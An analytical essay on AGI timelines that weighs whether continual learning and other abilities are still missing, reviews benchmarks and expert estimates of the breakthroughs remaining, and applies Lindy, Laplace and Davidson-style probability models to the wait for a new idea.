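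ARC Prize doesn't regard the latest scores as proof of AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and points out that its games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. ARC Prize (2025) wrote in its review of that year's competition that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new test targets an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not only known ones.

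Critics can reasonably call this moving the goalposts. Chollet answered that complaint in 2019, when he argued that skill at a task such as chess never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range. He designed ARC to be close to such a task, so he can't dismiss success on it as easily as success at chess. He can still say the range was too narrow. But inventing something new is a different ability from learning efficiently, so a poor score on ARC-AGI-4 would support a different claim from the one he made in 2019.

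## The argument that continual learning is missing

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but a new copy given the same game has to start from scratch. Developers freeze a model's weights before release, so the model retains what it learns during a task only while the information is in its context window (the text it can take into account at once) or in notes that the harness saves. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

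Continual learning is the ability to learn from new experience after training and retain it without losing earlier knowledge. Nearly every job requires some of it, so premise 2, that transformative AI needs the missing ability, is easier to defend here than for Chollet's puzzles.

### Why developers freeze the weights

Developers could keep training a model on data from its work, but they would face catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network learned earlier. Researchers described the problem in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests AI agents on sequences of professional assignments.

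Suppose a tiny network predicts how many people must approve an invoice. Weight a counts for every invoice, and weight b counts only if the client is foreign:

domestic invoice = a

foreign invoice = a + b

The weights a and b both start at zero, and training begins with foreign invoices, which need four approvals. The network adds the two weights to predict this number, so they rise together and stop at 2. Training then switches to domestic invoices, which need one approval and use only a. That weight falls to 1 while b stays at 2, so the network now predicts three approvals for a foreign invoice. It has lost the rule for foreign invoices, although nothing in the new data contradicted it. Setting a to 1 and b to 3 would fit both rules, and training finds these values if it mixes the two kinds of invoice.

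Mixing old examples in with new ones is a standard remedy for forgetting, and *How should a brain learn?* describes the brain similarly blending recent memories with older knowledge. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites findings that retraining only a network's output layers recovers earlier tasks fairly easily, which suggests that much of the seemingly forgotten knowledge survives in the earlier layers. The same essay describes an opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning later tasks.

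### Memory, sample efficiency and learning from one's own actions

People use "continual learning" for at least three abilities: remembering what was learned, learning from few examples (sample efficiency), and learning from the results of one's own actions. A system can have one without the others. Pre-training produces lasting memory, but it takes trillions of words. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned from its own moves, but it needed millions of games. Someone with amnesia may learn quickly during a conversation and remember none of it afterwards.

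Dwarkesh Patel's main complaint about LLMs is that they don't retain what they learn. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes spending perhaps a hundred hours on LLM tools to edit transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the results five out of ten, and they never improved. A model would start to pick up his style about four paragraphs into an essay, then lose it when the session ended. He compares writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil a page of notes. His human editors became good by noticing many small things that nobody had written down.

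Six months later he added a dilemma, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). AI companies were paying to train models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. If models will soon learn such things on the job, he argued, that training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But the training could still be worthwhile even if every copy could learn on the job, because teaching the model to use a spreadsheet once, before release, could be cheaper than having each customer's copy learn it.

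Ilya Sutskever is more concerned with how little models learn from each example. He told Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, while a classmate does nearly as well after 100 and will probably have the better career. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, so Sutskever infers that people have a better learning method. He thinks he knows something about the principle involved but declined to discuss it.

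Sutskever did discuss one ingredient, the value function, which estimates how well things are going before the outcome is known. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and training then applies that score to every step. A value function can identify a bad step immediately, just as a chess player knows at once that losing a piece was a mistake. Sutskever thinks a learner driver needs only about ten hours of practice partly because people have a very reliable sense of how well they are doing. But he also said that a model can do everything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly. Under the test for premise 3, a value function is therefore an efficiency gain, and more compute can substitute for it. His claim about generalisation would support premise 3, but he gave no mechanism for it.

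*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is about agents that learn from their own actions. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. They expect agents to learn from years-long streams of experience, with rewards based on measured results instead of a person's opinion of the answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep. They cite AlphaProof as an example of this approach. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

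Silver and Sutton offer little support for the claim that a breakthrough is missing, though people sometimes cite them for it. They write that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a strong enough foundation, and they count adapting within a context window as learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, go further on one point, arguing that the best deployed reinforcement learning agents never stop adapting, because conditions keep changing after release. Finding the reward may be the harder problem, since a firm may not learn for a year whether a contract was well drafted.

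### Byrnes's argument against notes

Steven Byrnes thinks the brain runs a learning algorithm that LLMs lack, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps changing the brain's connections. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he considers a transformer trained to imitate such an algorithm. His example is a program that starts out playing the Atari game Breakout badly and improves over a million rounds of practice. A transformer could learn to predict the program's moves during this practice. But once the transformer's weights are frozen, it would have to reproduce, using only its temporary activations, what the program achieves by changing its weights millions of times. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice because the only way to find out where a long course of learning leads is to run the learning algorithm.

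He draws the same conclusion about imitating people. An LLM can imitate someone who has just spent a month studying a new branch of mathematics, because its training data contains the results of such study, but it can't imitate the studying itself well enough to learn a field nobody has written about.

Byrnes proposes an experiment to show why notes won't help. Developers would train an LLM on data with all trace of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it hard questions that go beyond them. He predicts it would fail because the concepts build on one another, so that a reader can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication. A transformer has a fixed number of layers to build up that chain, and it starts again from the first layer for every token. A student's brain would change over several weeks until the early chapters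 became obvious to her.

One commenter replied that a model can get around the limit by writing down what it has understood in a form that its early layers can use, and that reinforcement learning could reward it for writing such explanations well. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's own notes would just be more textbook material. Chain-of-thought prompting did overcome the same limit for long calculations, but there the model only needs to carry forward the last result. With written explanations, it would have to unpack each concept again every time it used it.

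Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view. The proof is far too long for a context window, so Claude had to use files as memory while building later theorems on earlier ones. But the concepts weren't new, so the project shows only that written memory can support a huge cumulative effort, which isn't quite what Byrnes denies.

### What notes and long contexts achieve

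Many people think AI doesn't need to learn the way humans do. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and suggests that million-token context windows, good retrieval and better base models may be enough.

To test this, a researcher has to separate learning from being good at the job already. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do so by running each system twice, once with its past experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculate

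gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it added 15 of the 60 points it could have added. In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels, where electronics prices are in cents and all others are in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

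The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, had a gain of 25.4% with no special memory. The same model with a notepad reached 18.2%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, reached 8.6% and cost more than any other system. Agents often kept a mistaken early belief after feedback had shown it to be wrong.

Other studies suggest that badly organised notes are worse than none. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code and saved instructions that passed a test. With one shared memory, it did slightly worse on average than an agent that never updated its notes, because advice from one kind of repair interfered with another. Filing the instructions by type of task fixed this and, in a controlled comparison, raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. *Always-On Agents* (2026),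 a survey, reports that when a model repeatedly condenses its own notes, they help at first but later make it perform worse than it does with no memory.

These are real weaknesses, but filing notes by topic is ordinary engineering, so the results are better evidence of immature tools than of a missing concept.

### Changing the weights after release

Periodic retraining is the most conventional alternative. In a reply to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, wrote that companies could add a round of training every week and eventually every day, using data from real work. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has already done this with its Composer model, in some cases every five hours. But this improves one model for all its users and doesn't teach it how a particular firm works.

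In the same comments, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued that reinforcement learning could resemble how people learn at work, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but he regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. For Patel's transcripts, he thought simple fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough.

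Test-time training goes further and updates weights while the model is in use. One version, mentioned in the comments on *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, trains a transformer on text as it reads it, after earlier training has prepared it to benefit from these updates. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, uses a second network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the LLM without a training run. Byrnes called such ideas cool but did not think they amounted to real continual learning.

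Google's Nested Learning is the most ambitious of these proposals. In an ordinary transformer, attention (the part that combines information from different words) responds to every new token, while the feed-forward blocks, which hold much of the model's long-term knowledge, never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues add a chain of blocks that update at different rates between these two extremes. The fast blocks adapt quickly but also forget quickly, and the slower ones can restore some of what is lost because they change rarely.

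The team adapted Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights in this way and taught them new categories of text, such as 77 kinds of bank enquiry. They beat the same models using only their context windows, as well as an older method that protects important weights. Hope, a complete new architecture based on the idea, did less well at finding several facts buried in a long text:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
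|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 79.4% | 61.4% |
| Hope | 29.4% | 14.8% |
| Hope with standard attention | 80.2% | 60.8% |

The last row matters most for timelines because it shows the new memory working alongside standard attention with almost no loss on this test. This fits Hassabis's view that the missing pieces will be additions to current models. But the models were small, and sorting bank enquiries is much simpler than learning a profession.

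### An assistant's first six months at a firm

Patel's test is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. He gave it even odds of arriving by 2032. An office assistant is a similar example.

Suppose the assistant handles 40 jobs each weekday and receives 20 corrections a week. After 26 weeks, its 520 corrections, at 60 tokens each, total about 31,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token context window. The full record of its 5,200 jobs, at 5,000 tokens each, totals 26 million tokens, so the assistant must summarise or search it.

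Notes should therefore work well for anything a manager can state, such as who signs off large payments or which client wants figures in euros. They will work less well when a rule changes, if agents keep relying on old beliefs, though dating the new note and telling the agent to delete the old one would help. They will work least well for judgement nobody has put into words, such as how blunt to be with a nervous client. Fine-tuning has to help there, but 520 corrections may be too few for a model that learns little from each. The firm could have the model invent practice cases, if the model can tell good answers from bad ones.

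*Continual Learning Exam* is the closest published test of this argument. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task has five assignments in one role, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The model's weights stay frozen, but agents keep notes and skills. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

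Those scores may not reflect a failure to learn. An agent that neither learned nor got worse, with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment, would finish about 24% of ladders and pass about 46% of assignments. The result for feedback is stronger evidence, because most managers would expect a new employee to improve more after being told exactly what to fix. When agents received a diagnosis of what was wrong and one chance to revise, the typical system passed only 5.3 percentage points more of the assignments, even though every extra pass also opened up another assignment.

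So the economic reply holds for much routine office work but looks weaker for jobs that depend on taste. It may also hold for AI research, as Kokotajlo suspected. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate that research before it matches the best people at learning from few examples. The commenter who debated Byrnes argued that machine learning already has well-developed concepts, so an AI doing this research might not need to invent a new field to make progress.

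### What would show that a new idea is needed

One useful test is whether successive models gain more from experience. If each new model does better on its first day at a firm but improves no more over six months than its predecessor did, then scaling and ordinary engineering are not supplying the ability to learn from experience. If the gain rises with each generation, that would be evidence against premise 3. Asawa and colleagues found the highest gain with Sonnet 4.6, although they also tested the more capable Opus 4.7. This suggests that the gain doesn't simply follow general ability, but it is too little evidence to establish a trend.

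Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would be more decisive if the same model could also train on the textbooks, on exercises it writes for itself and on its own corrected mistakes, with a generous compute budget. Failure with frozen weights would show only that text can't replace weight changes, and developers already know how to change weights. If the model answers the hard questions after training, the remaining problem is cost. If it still fails, and larger models fail in the same way, while students learn the subject from the same books, then existing learning methods lack something that people have.

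## How many breakthroughs remain

LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and the people who stress continual learning each name a missing ability, but developing all four may take fewer than four breakthroughs. One breakthrough might supply several abilities, and developers may achieve others with existing methods. The number of breakthroughs matters for timelines because some can only follow others, so the waits for them add up.

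### Estimates from none to two

Demis Hassabis has given the best-known number. He told the news site Axios in December 2025 that AGI needed "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs" beyond scaling, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. In January 2026 he still leaned towards thinking they were needed. By April, in a conversation published as Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he put the chance that any big idea is missing at "about 50-50", and he didn't think there were more than one or two. Taken literally, that implies an average of between half and one missing idea. Even if no big idea is missing, he expects some "incremental innovation" to be needed.

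In October, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI within two to three years. Neither Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* nor 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives a new count of the breakthroughs remaining. The 24matins article takes its list of obstacles from the April conversation and attributes his confidence partly to progress with autonomous agents. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) adds that in April he had called computing power the biggest bottleneck. He may have shortened his forecast because he thinks a missing idea is close, or because he no longer thinks one is missing.

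Hassabis is counting the breakthroughs needed to build a system with every cognitive ability people have. Kanchwala describes Hassabis's "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. Yet Hassabis's April list of unsolved problems consists of continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency, and doesn't include invention. Either he expects invention to follow once the other problems are solved, or his count leaves out something his test requires.

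Other researchers agree that something is missing but give no number. In late 2025, Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, summarised his colleagues' views. According to Ojha in *The Man Who Can't Be Moved*, Brown said researchers largely agree that current methods are enough for an enormous economic impact, that AGI will need further breakthroughs, and that these will probably come within five to 20 years. This is one insider's impression, but it distinguishes transformative AI from AGI, as premise 2 requires. *A Bear Case*, a more pessimistic forum forecast from 2025, predicts that no known way of improving AI will be enough for AGI and gives no dates.

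Sam Altman comes closest to saying that no breakthroughs remain, though he also expects a new architecture as important as the transformer. He told Kantrowitz in late 2025 that AGI is a vague term and that he wished people would agree that we had "sort of whooshed by" it. Hassabis replied that AGI should not become a marketing term. Dario Amodei's forecasts also leave little room for a missing idea, but his milestone is AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. A system could reach that milestone without producing a theory like general relativity, so Amodei could be right that it needs no new idea even if Hassabis is right that AGI needs one or two.

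### The survey in which 76% doubted scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the most cited survey on this question in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. People often summarize this as a belief that LLMs will not reach AGI, but the question covered all current approaches.

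AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. People chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. The mostly academic sample could bias the result in either direction, because academics see less of what the leading companies are building but also have less money at stake. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) advises scepticism towards people with a financial stake in a technology they are assessing, which applies to Hassabis, Altman and Amodei.

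The question did not ask how many ideas are missing, which ones, or how long they would take to find. Someone who expected a modest new idea within a year and someone who thought the field should start again could both answer "very unlikely". The result therefore supports premise 3 and is silent on premise 4. Nor did the wording settle what AGI means, and Francesca Rossi, who led the study, told Brodsky that different people mean different things by it. "Current approaches" was changing too, since the study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as reasoning models were appearing. (A second figure from the survey, that 77% would put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, is about priorities and not about feasibility.)

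Later results cast doubt on another of the survey's answers. Among people who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Four months after the survey's publication, two language models solved most of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems in ordinary prose. Olympiad problems are only one kind of reasoning, but the models used much less symbolic machinery than a majority of specialists had expected to need.

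The panel of 24 researchers behind the study made its own list of gaps, which includes long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past episodes, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Three of these five overlap with Hassabis's list of four.

### Why the count is unstable

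People can split or merge ideas almost at will when counting breakthroughs. The transformer usually counts as one idea, but it combines attention (introduced for translation in 2014), shortcut connections between layers (2015) and a method of stabilising training (2016). It could count as one breakthrough, as four, or as clever engineering with old parts. The same difficulty affects any estimate of the share of necessary insights already found, such as the one by the Median Group, a small research organisation.

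Gaps are no easier to count. In January Hassabis named four: continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning. The first three all concern what a system retains, so one could merge them and count two gaps. One could instead split continual learning into lasting memory, learning from few examples, and learning from one's own actions, and count six. Any of these gaps might need several ideas, or none if it closes as models improve.

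Some gaps also become visible only after others have closed. Few people complained in 2018 that language models failed to learn on the job, because the models weren't yet capable enough to be given jobs. Similarly, failures at simple logic are a surprising inconsistency only in a system that can also do advanced mathematics. A list of gaps made today probably leaves out problems that developers will discover once agents can remember what they learned last month.

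### Two lists from before 2020

Old lists of missing breakthroughs offer a rough check on new ones. *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on controlling advanced AI by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, names four areas where he expected conceptual breakthroughs. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Hassabis and three colleagues, lists four missing abilities. The table leaves out its fifth item, which is about tools for analysing networks. The verdicts are rough, and someone else could reasonably move several of them up or down.

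| Missing ability | List | State in December 2026 | What brought it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Russell | Largely achieved | Scale, using an idea from 2017 |
| Building new concepts on earlier ones | Russell | Partly achieved | Scale, further training and written notes |
| Discovering high-level actions | Russell | Largely achieved on computers, not in robots | Scale and reinforcement learning |
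| Managing one's own thinking | Russell | Largely achieved | Reasoning training, arguably a new idea |
| Intuitive physics | Hassabis | Partly achieved | Scale and new designs for video models |
| Learning from few examples | Hassabis | Achieved within a context window, not in training | Scale |
| Transferring knowledge to new areas | Hassabis | Largely achieved | Scale, using an older idea |
| Imagination and planning | Hassabis | Largely achieved on computers, not in robots | Reasoning training and better harnesses |

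Language is the clearest success. The transformer was already two years old when Russell's book came out, so the field had the main idea but didn't yet know how far it would go. McDowell (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that the effectiveness of transformers for language was probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. Hassabis was also struck that a system could learn language from the internet without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. He suspects that some experience of the world reaches the models through the people who rate their answers. A list of missing breakthroughs that included "learning language through a body" would have counted one that language models turned out not to need.

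Russell's second item is only partly achieved. Claude built thousands of results on top of one another when it formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, but people supplied the concepts.

Russell wanted machines to discover useful high-level actions for themselves, such as standing up, instead of planning every movement of every motor. Software agents now divide long projects into sensible steps, but they have mostly learned those steps from human writing, where people have already named things like "write a test" or "book a flight". Text helps much less with motor control, and V-JEPA 2 still needed people to divide its longer tasks into stages.

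Managing one's thinking means deciding which line of thought is worth pursuing and when to stop. Reasoning models abandon failed approaches and try others, though users still often choose how much effort a model should spend. This looked hard in late 2021, when Noam Brown doubted that AGI would arrive within a decade because nobody had a general way to turn extra computation into better answers while a model was in use. He called this an extremely hard research problem and expected it to take at least ten years. According to TubeGraph's summary of a podcast in which he looked back on his forecast, the field largely solved it in two or three years.

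The items on the 2017 list show a similar pattern. Knowledge transfers between areas. For example, developers have built robot controllers on models first trained on text and images. Training a network on one task and adapting it to another was already common in computer vision. Few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, improved sharply with GPT-3's size in 2020. But training still takes vastly more data than a person gets, so whether this gap has closed depends on whether one means learning from a prompt or learning during training. Models can plan well enough to win unfamiliar games, but video models still get some basic physics wrong.

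The 2017 paper also discussed continual learning, but as an area of present progress, because DeepMind had just published a method that protects the weights most important to earlier tasks. Nine years later, Hassabis puts the same problem at the top of his list of what is missing. A result that looks like the start of a solution in small networks may not carry over to the systems that eventually matter.

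### What this implies for present lists

None of these eight abilities needed its own breakthrough to reach its current level. The transformer, far more computation, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers improved nearly all of them at once. Someone in 2019 who expected breakthroughs in Russell's four areas to come one after another would have greatly underestimated progress over the next seven years.

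The parts still open are lasting learning, learning from little data, and competence in the physical world, which are much the same gaps that researchers name now. Years of rapid growth in training computation have not closed them. This is better evidence for premise 3 than the survey is, because it is based on what scaling has failed to finish. It isn't conclusive, since models have improved at all three.

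Hindsight makes it hard to count past breakthroughs. Brown's problem was a major research question in 2021, but many people now regard the answer as engineering. If researchers reclassify each breakthrough as engineering once it works, past progress will always appear to have needed very few, and people will conclude that future progress needs none. Critics can make the opposite mistake by counting any useful addition to an LLM as the breakthrough they had asked for. The next dispute of this kind may be over continual learning. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a technique for changing a deployed model over time "has not been cracked yet". If a company succeeds by training a small set of extra weights every night, people could point out that every component existed in 2021.

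A more useful estimate would give each gap its own chance of closing without a new idea, and also estimate how closely the gaps are linked. Suppose each of the four problems on Hassabis's April list has a 50% chance. If they are independent, there is a 1 in 16 chance that none needs a new idea and a 31% chance that three or more do. That is far from Hassabis's estimate, which gave even odds that no new ideas are needed and a maximum of two. To get even odds with independent gaps, each would need about an 84% chance of closing through ordinary work. Otherwise the gaps must be linked, so that whatever closes one tends to close the others. The old lists suggest that the gaps are linked, because the same few advances improved language, planning and transfer together. But the abilities those advances left unfinished may be the least connected to the rest.

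## Modelling the wait for a single idea

Suppose human-level AI needs exactly one idea that nobody has had yet. Nobody can say when that idea will arrive, but simple probability models can turn assumptions about the search into a range of waiting times. These models bear directly on premise 4, that the idea will take a long time to arrive.

### A constant chance of success

The simplest model gives the idea a constant arrival rate, r, which is the chance per unit of time that somebody finds it, given that nobody has found it yet. Then

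P(still waiting after t years) = e^(−rt)

With a rate r of 0.1 per year, the mean wait is 1/r, or ten years. The chance that the idea arrives within five years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Half of waits end within about seven years, but 14% last more than 20.

With a constant rate of success, the expected further wait doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. If ten years pass without success, the mean further wait is still ten years and the chance of success in the next five is still 39%. Radioactive atoms behave like this, since an atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next year than a new one of the same kind. LeCun's point that AI has proved harder than people expected for 70 years would therefore not change the forecast for the next ten made by someone who knew the rate.

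### An unknown rate

Nobody knows the rate at which an idea will be found, so years without success lower the estimated chance of finding it soon. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be easy, with a mean wait of five years, or hard, with a mean wait of 50. The chance of finding it in the first year is about 10%. An easy idea has only a 14% chance of remaining unfound after ten years, while a hard one has an 82% chance, so after ten years without success the odds are about six to one that the idea is hard. The chance of finding it in the next year is then about 4%.

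The expected remaining wait grows as years pass without success, even though the idea has not become harder to find. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this happens quite generally when the rate of discovery is constant but unknown, because each year of failure is evidence against the higher rates.

The Lindy rule comes from treating all rates as equally likely at the start, instead of just two. A rate r has a probability e^(−ra) of producing a years of failure, so after those years each rate has a weight proportional to e^(−ra). Multiplying by a makes the weights add up to one. The chance of waiting more than t further years is the average of e^(−rt) over these weights, with r running from zero to infinity:

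∫ a·e^(−ra)·e^(−rt) dr = a / (a + t)

When t equals a, this is one half, so the median further wait equals the time already waited. There is a 25% chance of success within a third of that time, and a 10% chance that the further wait will be more than nine times that time. The mean is infinite because rates very close to zero remain possible, so only the median and other percentiles are useful.

### Where to start the clock

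In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applied this rule to the wait for a new paradigm, counting first from the transformer, nine years earlier, and then from modern deep learning, 16 years earlier. Counting from the transformer gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years and a median wait of nine years. Counting from deep learning gives a 25% chance within about five years and a median wait of 16 years.

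His own list of landmarks also includes reasoning models, in 2024. If the missing idea is about as big as that one, the same rule gives a median wait of two years. One could also count from when researchers first described the problem. For continual learning, that was 1989, when they identified catastrophic forgetting.

| Clock starts at | Years waited by 2026 | 25% chance within | Median further wait | Chance within four years |
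|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 67% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 20% |
| Catastrophic forgetting (1989) | 37 | about 12 years | 37 years | 10% |

The last column matters for premise 4. If a compute-centric forecast gives 2030, the idea has about four years to arrive without causing a delay. The chance that it does ranges from 10% to 67%. Every row uses the same formula, so the whole difference comes from a judgement about what sort of idea is missing, which is what people already disagreed about. When Hassabis spoke of "transformer-level" breakthroughs, he was in effect choosing the second row.

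Using more of the historical record helps less than one might hope. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, extend the formula to cases with several past successes. If S successes have occurred in the T years since the first of them, the chance of none in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

Alexander's list has four landmarks since 2010: deep learning, the transformer, the training method behind chatbots, and reasoning models. With S = 4 and T = 16, the median wait for another is three years, but this estimate depends on a judgement about which landmarks to include. Counting only deep learning and the transformer raises it to nearly seven years. Starting from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 gives five landmarks in 59 years and a median wait of about nine years.

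Alexander regards the Lindy rule as a useful upper bound on the wait because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast. Sevilla and Erdil give a reason to doubt that bound, warning that their rule predicts too short a wait when there was good reason to expect a long one and the observation period has been short. The two-year clock is the clearest case, since a couple of years without a breakthrough is weak evidence about how long the wait will be.

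### When the rule fails

The physicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same formula by arguing instead that people should not expect to be observing something at a special moment in its life. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that this argument cannot support a forecast about anything whose age is known. Learning something's age rules out shorter lifespans, and the rest of the forecast depends on what one believed about lifespans beforehand.

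Gott's rule gives a dog a 50% chance of living to twice its current age. In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs, all more than ten years old, that it would not live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs were dead. Caves concludes that the rule is reasonable only when there is no identifiable time scale, such as a dog's normal lifespan.

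Baseball is a closer comparison than the dogs, because missing ideas have no normal lifespan. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning it by 2005, the year they did win, while giving every club an equal chance each season would have made it 26%. A team with new players gets a fresh chance every year, so what happened in 1950 hardly matters. Research is similar to the extent that new people and faster computers make this year's search different from the one in 1989.

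The Lindy rule is weakest for very long waits, because these depend on rates near zero. Ord shows that if the rate certainly exceeds some minimum, the Lindy effect eventually fades and the model behaves like one with a constant rate. Suppose so many well-funded researchers want an idea that its chance of arriving is at least 2% a year. With the transformer clock, the median wait then falls only from nine years to just under seven, but the time by which success is 90% likely falls from 81 years to about 35. A forecaster who thinks some minimum effort is guaranteed can therefore accept Alexander's median and still reject the 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years.

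Ord's own forecast has a similarly long tail. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three years to 100, while a Lindy curve with the same 12-year median would run from 16 months to 108 years. The upper ends are close, but Ord thinks success in the next year or two is less likely than the Lindy curve implies. That is sensible, since he can take into account what current systems still do badly, which the curve leaves out.

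### Davidson's sceptical starting point

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy deals with prior beliefs much more carefully. Davidson asks what someone should believe who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and has learned only how much effort and computation went into the field each year and that AGI has not arrived. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

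The report begins with Laplace's rule of succession. After N failed trials and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(N + 2). By 2020 the field had failed for 64 years, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing for another 16 years was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

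Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the effect of that arbitrary choice with earthquakes. A region has had none for ten years, and its architects want to know the chance of another quiet decade. Laplace's rule gives 2/3 if a trial is a decade and 11/21 if a trial is a year. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches one half, which is the Lindy rule's answer. The Lindy rule is therefore Laplace's rule for continuous time, and its estimates for a search that has only just begun are unreasonably optimistic in the same way.

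Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-trial probability directly, using the record of comparable projects. If it is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is, in the version the report mostly uses,

1 / (N + n)

Davidson's central value for the chance of AGI in the field's first calendar year is 1/300. The Lindy rule gives the same results if we add 299 years of failure before the field began. By the end of 2020 the total is 299 + 64 = 363 years of failure, and the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is 16/379, or about 4%.

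The 1/300 comes from several comparisons, all of which Davidson considers fairly weak. In 11 successful cases, a serious scientific field took a median of 75 years to achieve an ambitious goal, but this leaves out the fields that failed. Technologies that transform work and society have been rare, which suggests a first-trial probability below about 1/130. Davidson considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable, which gives estimates for 2036 from 1.5% to 9%.

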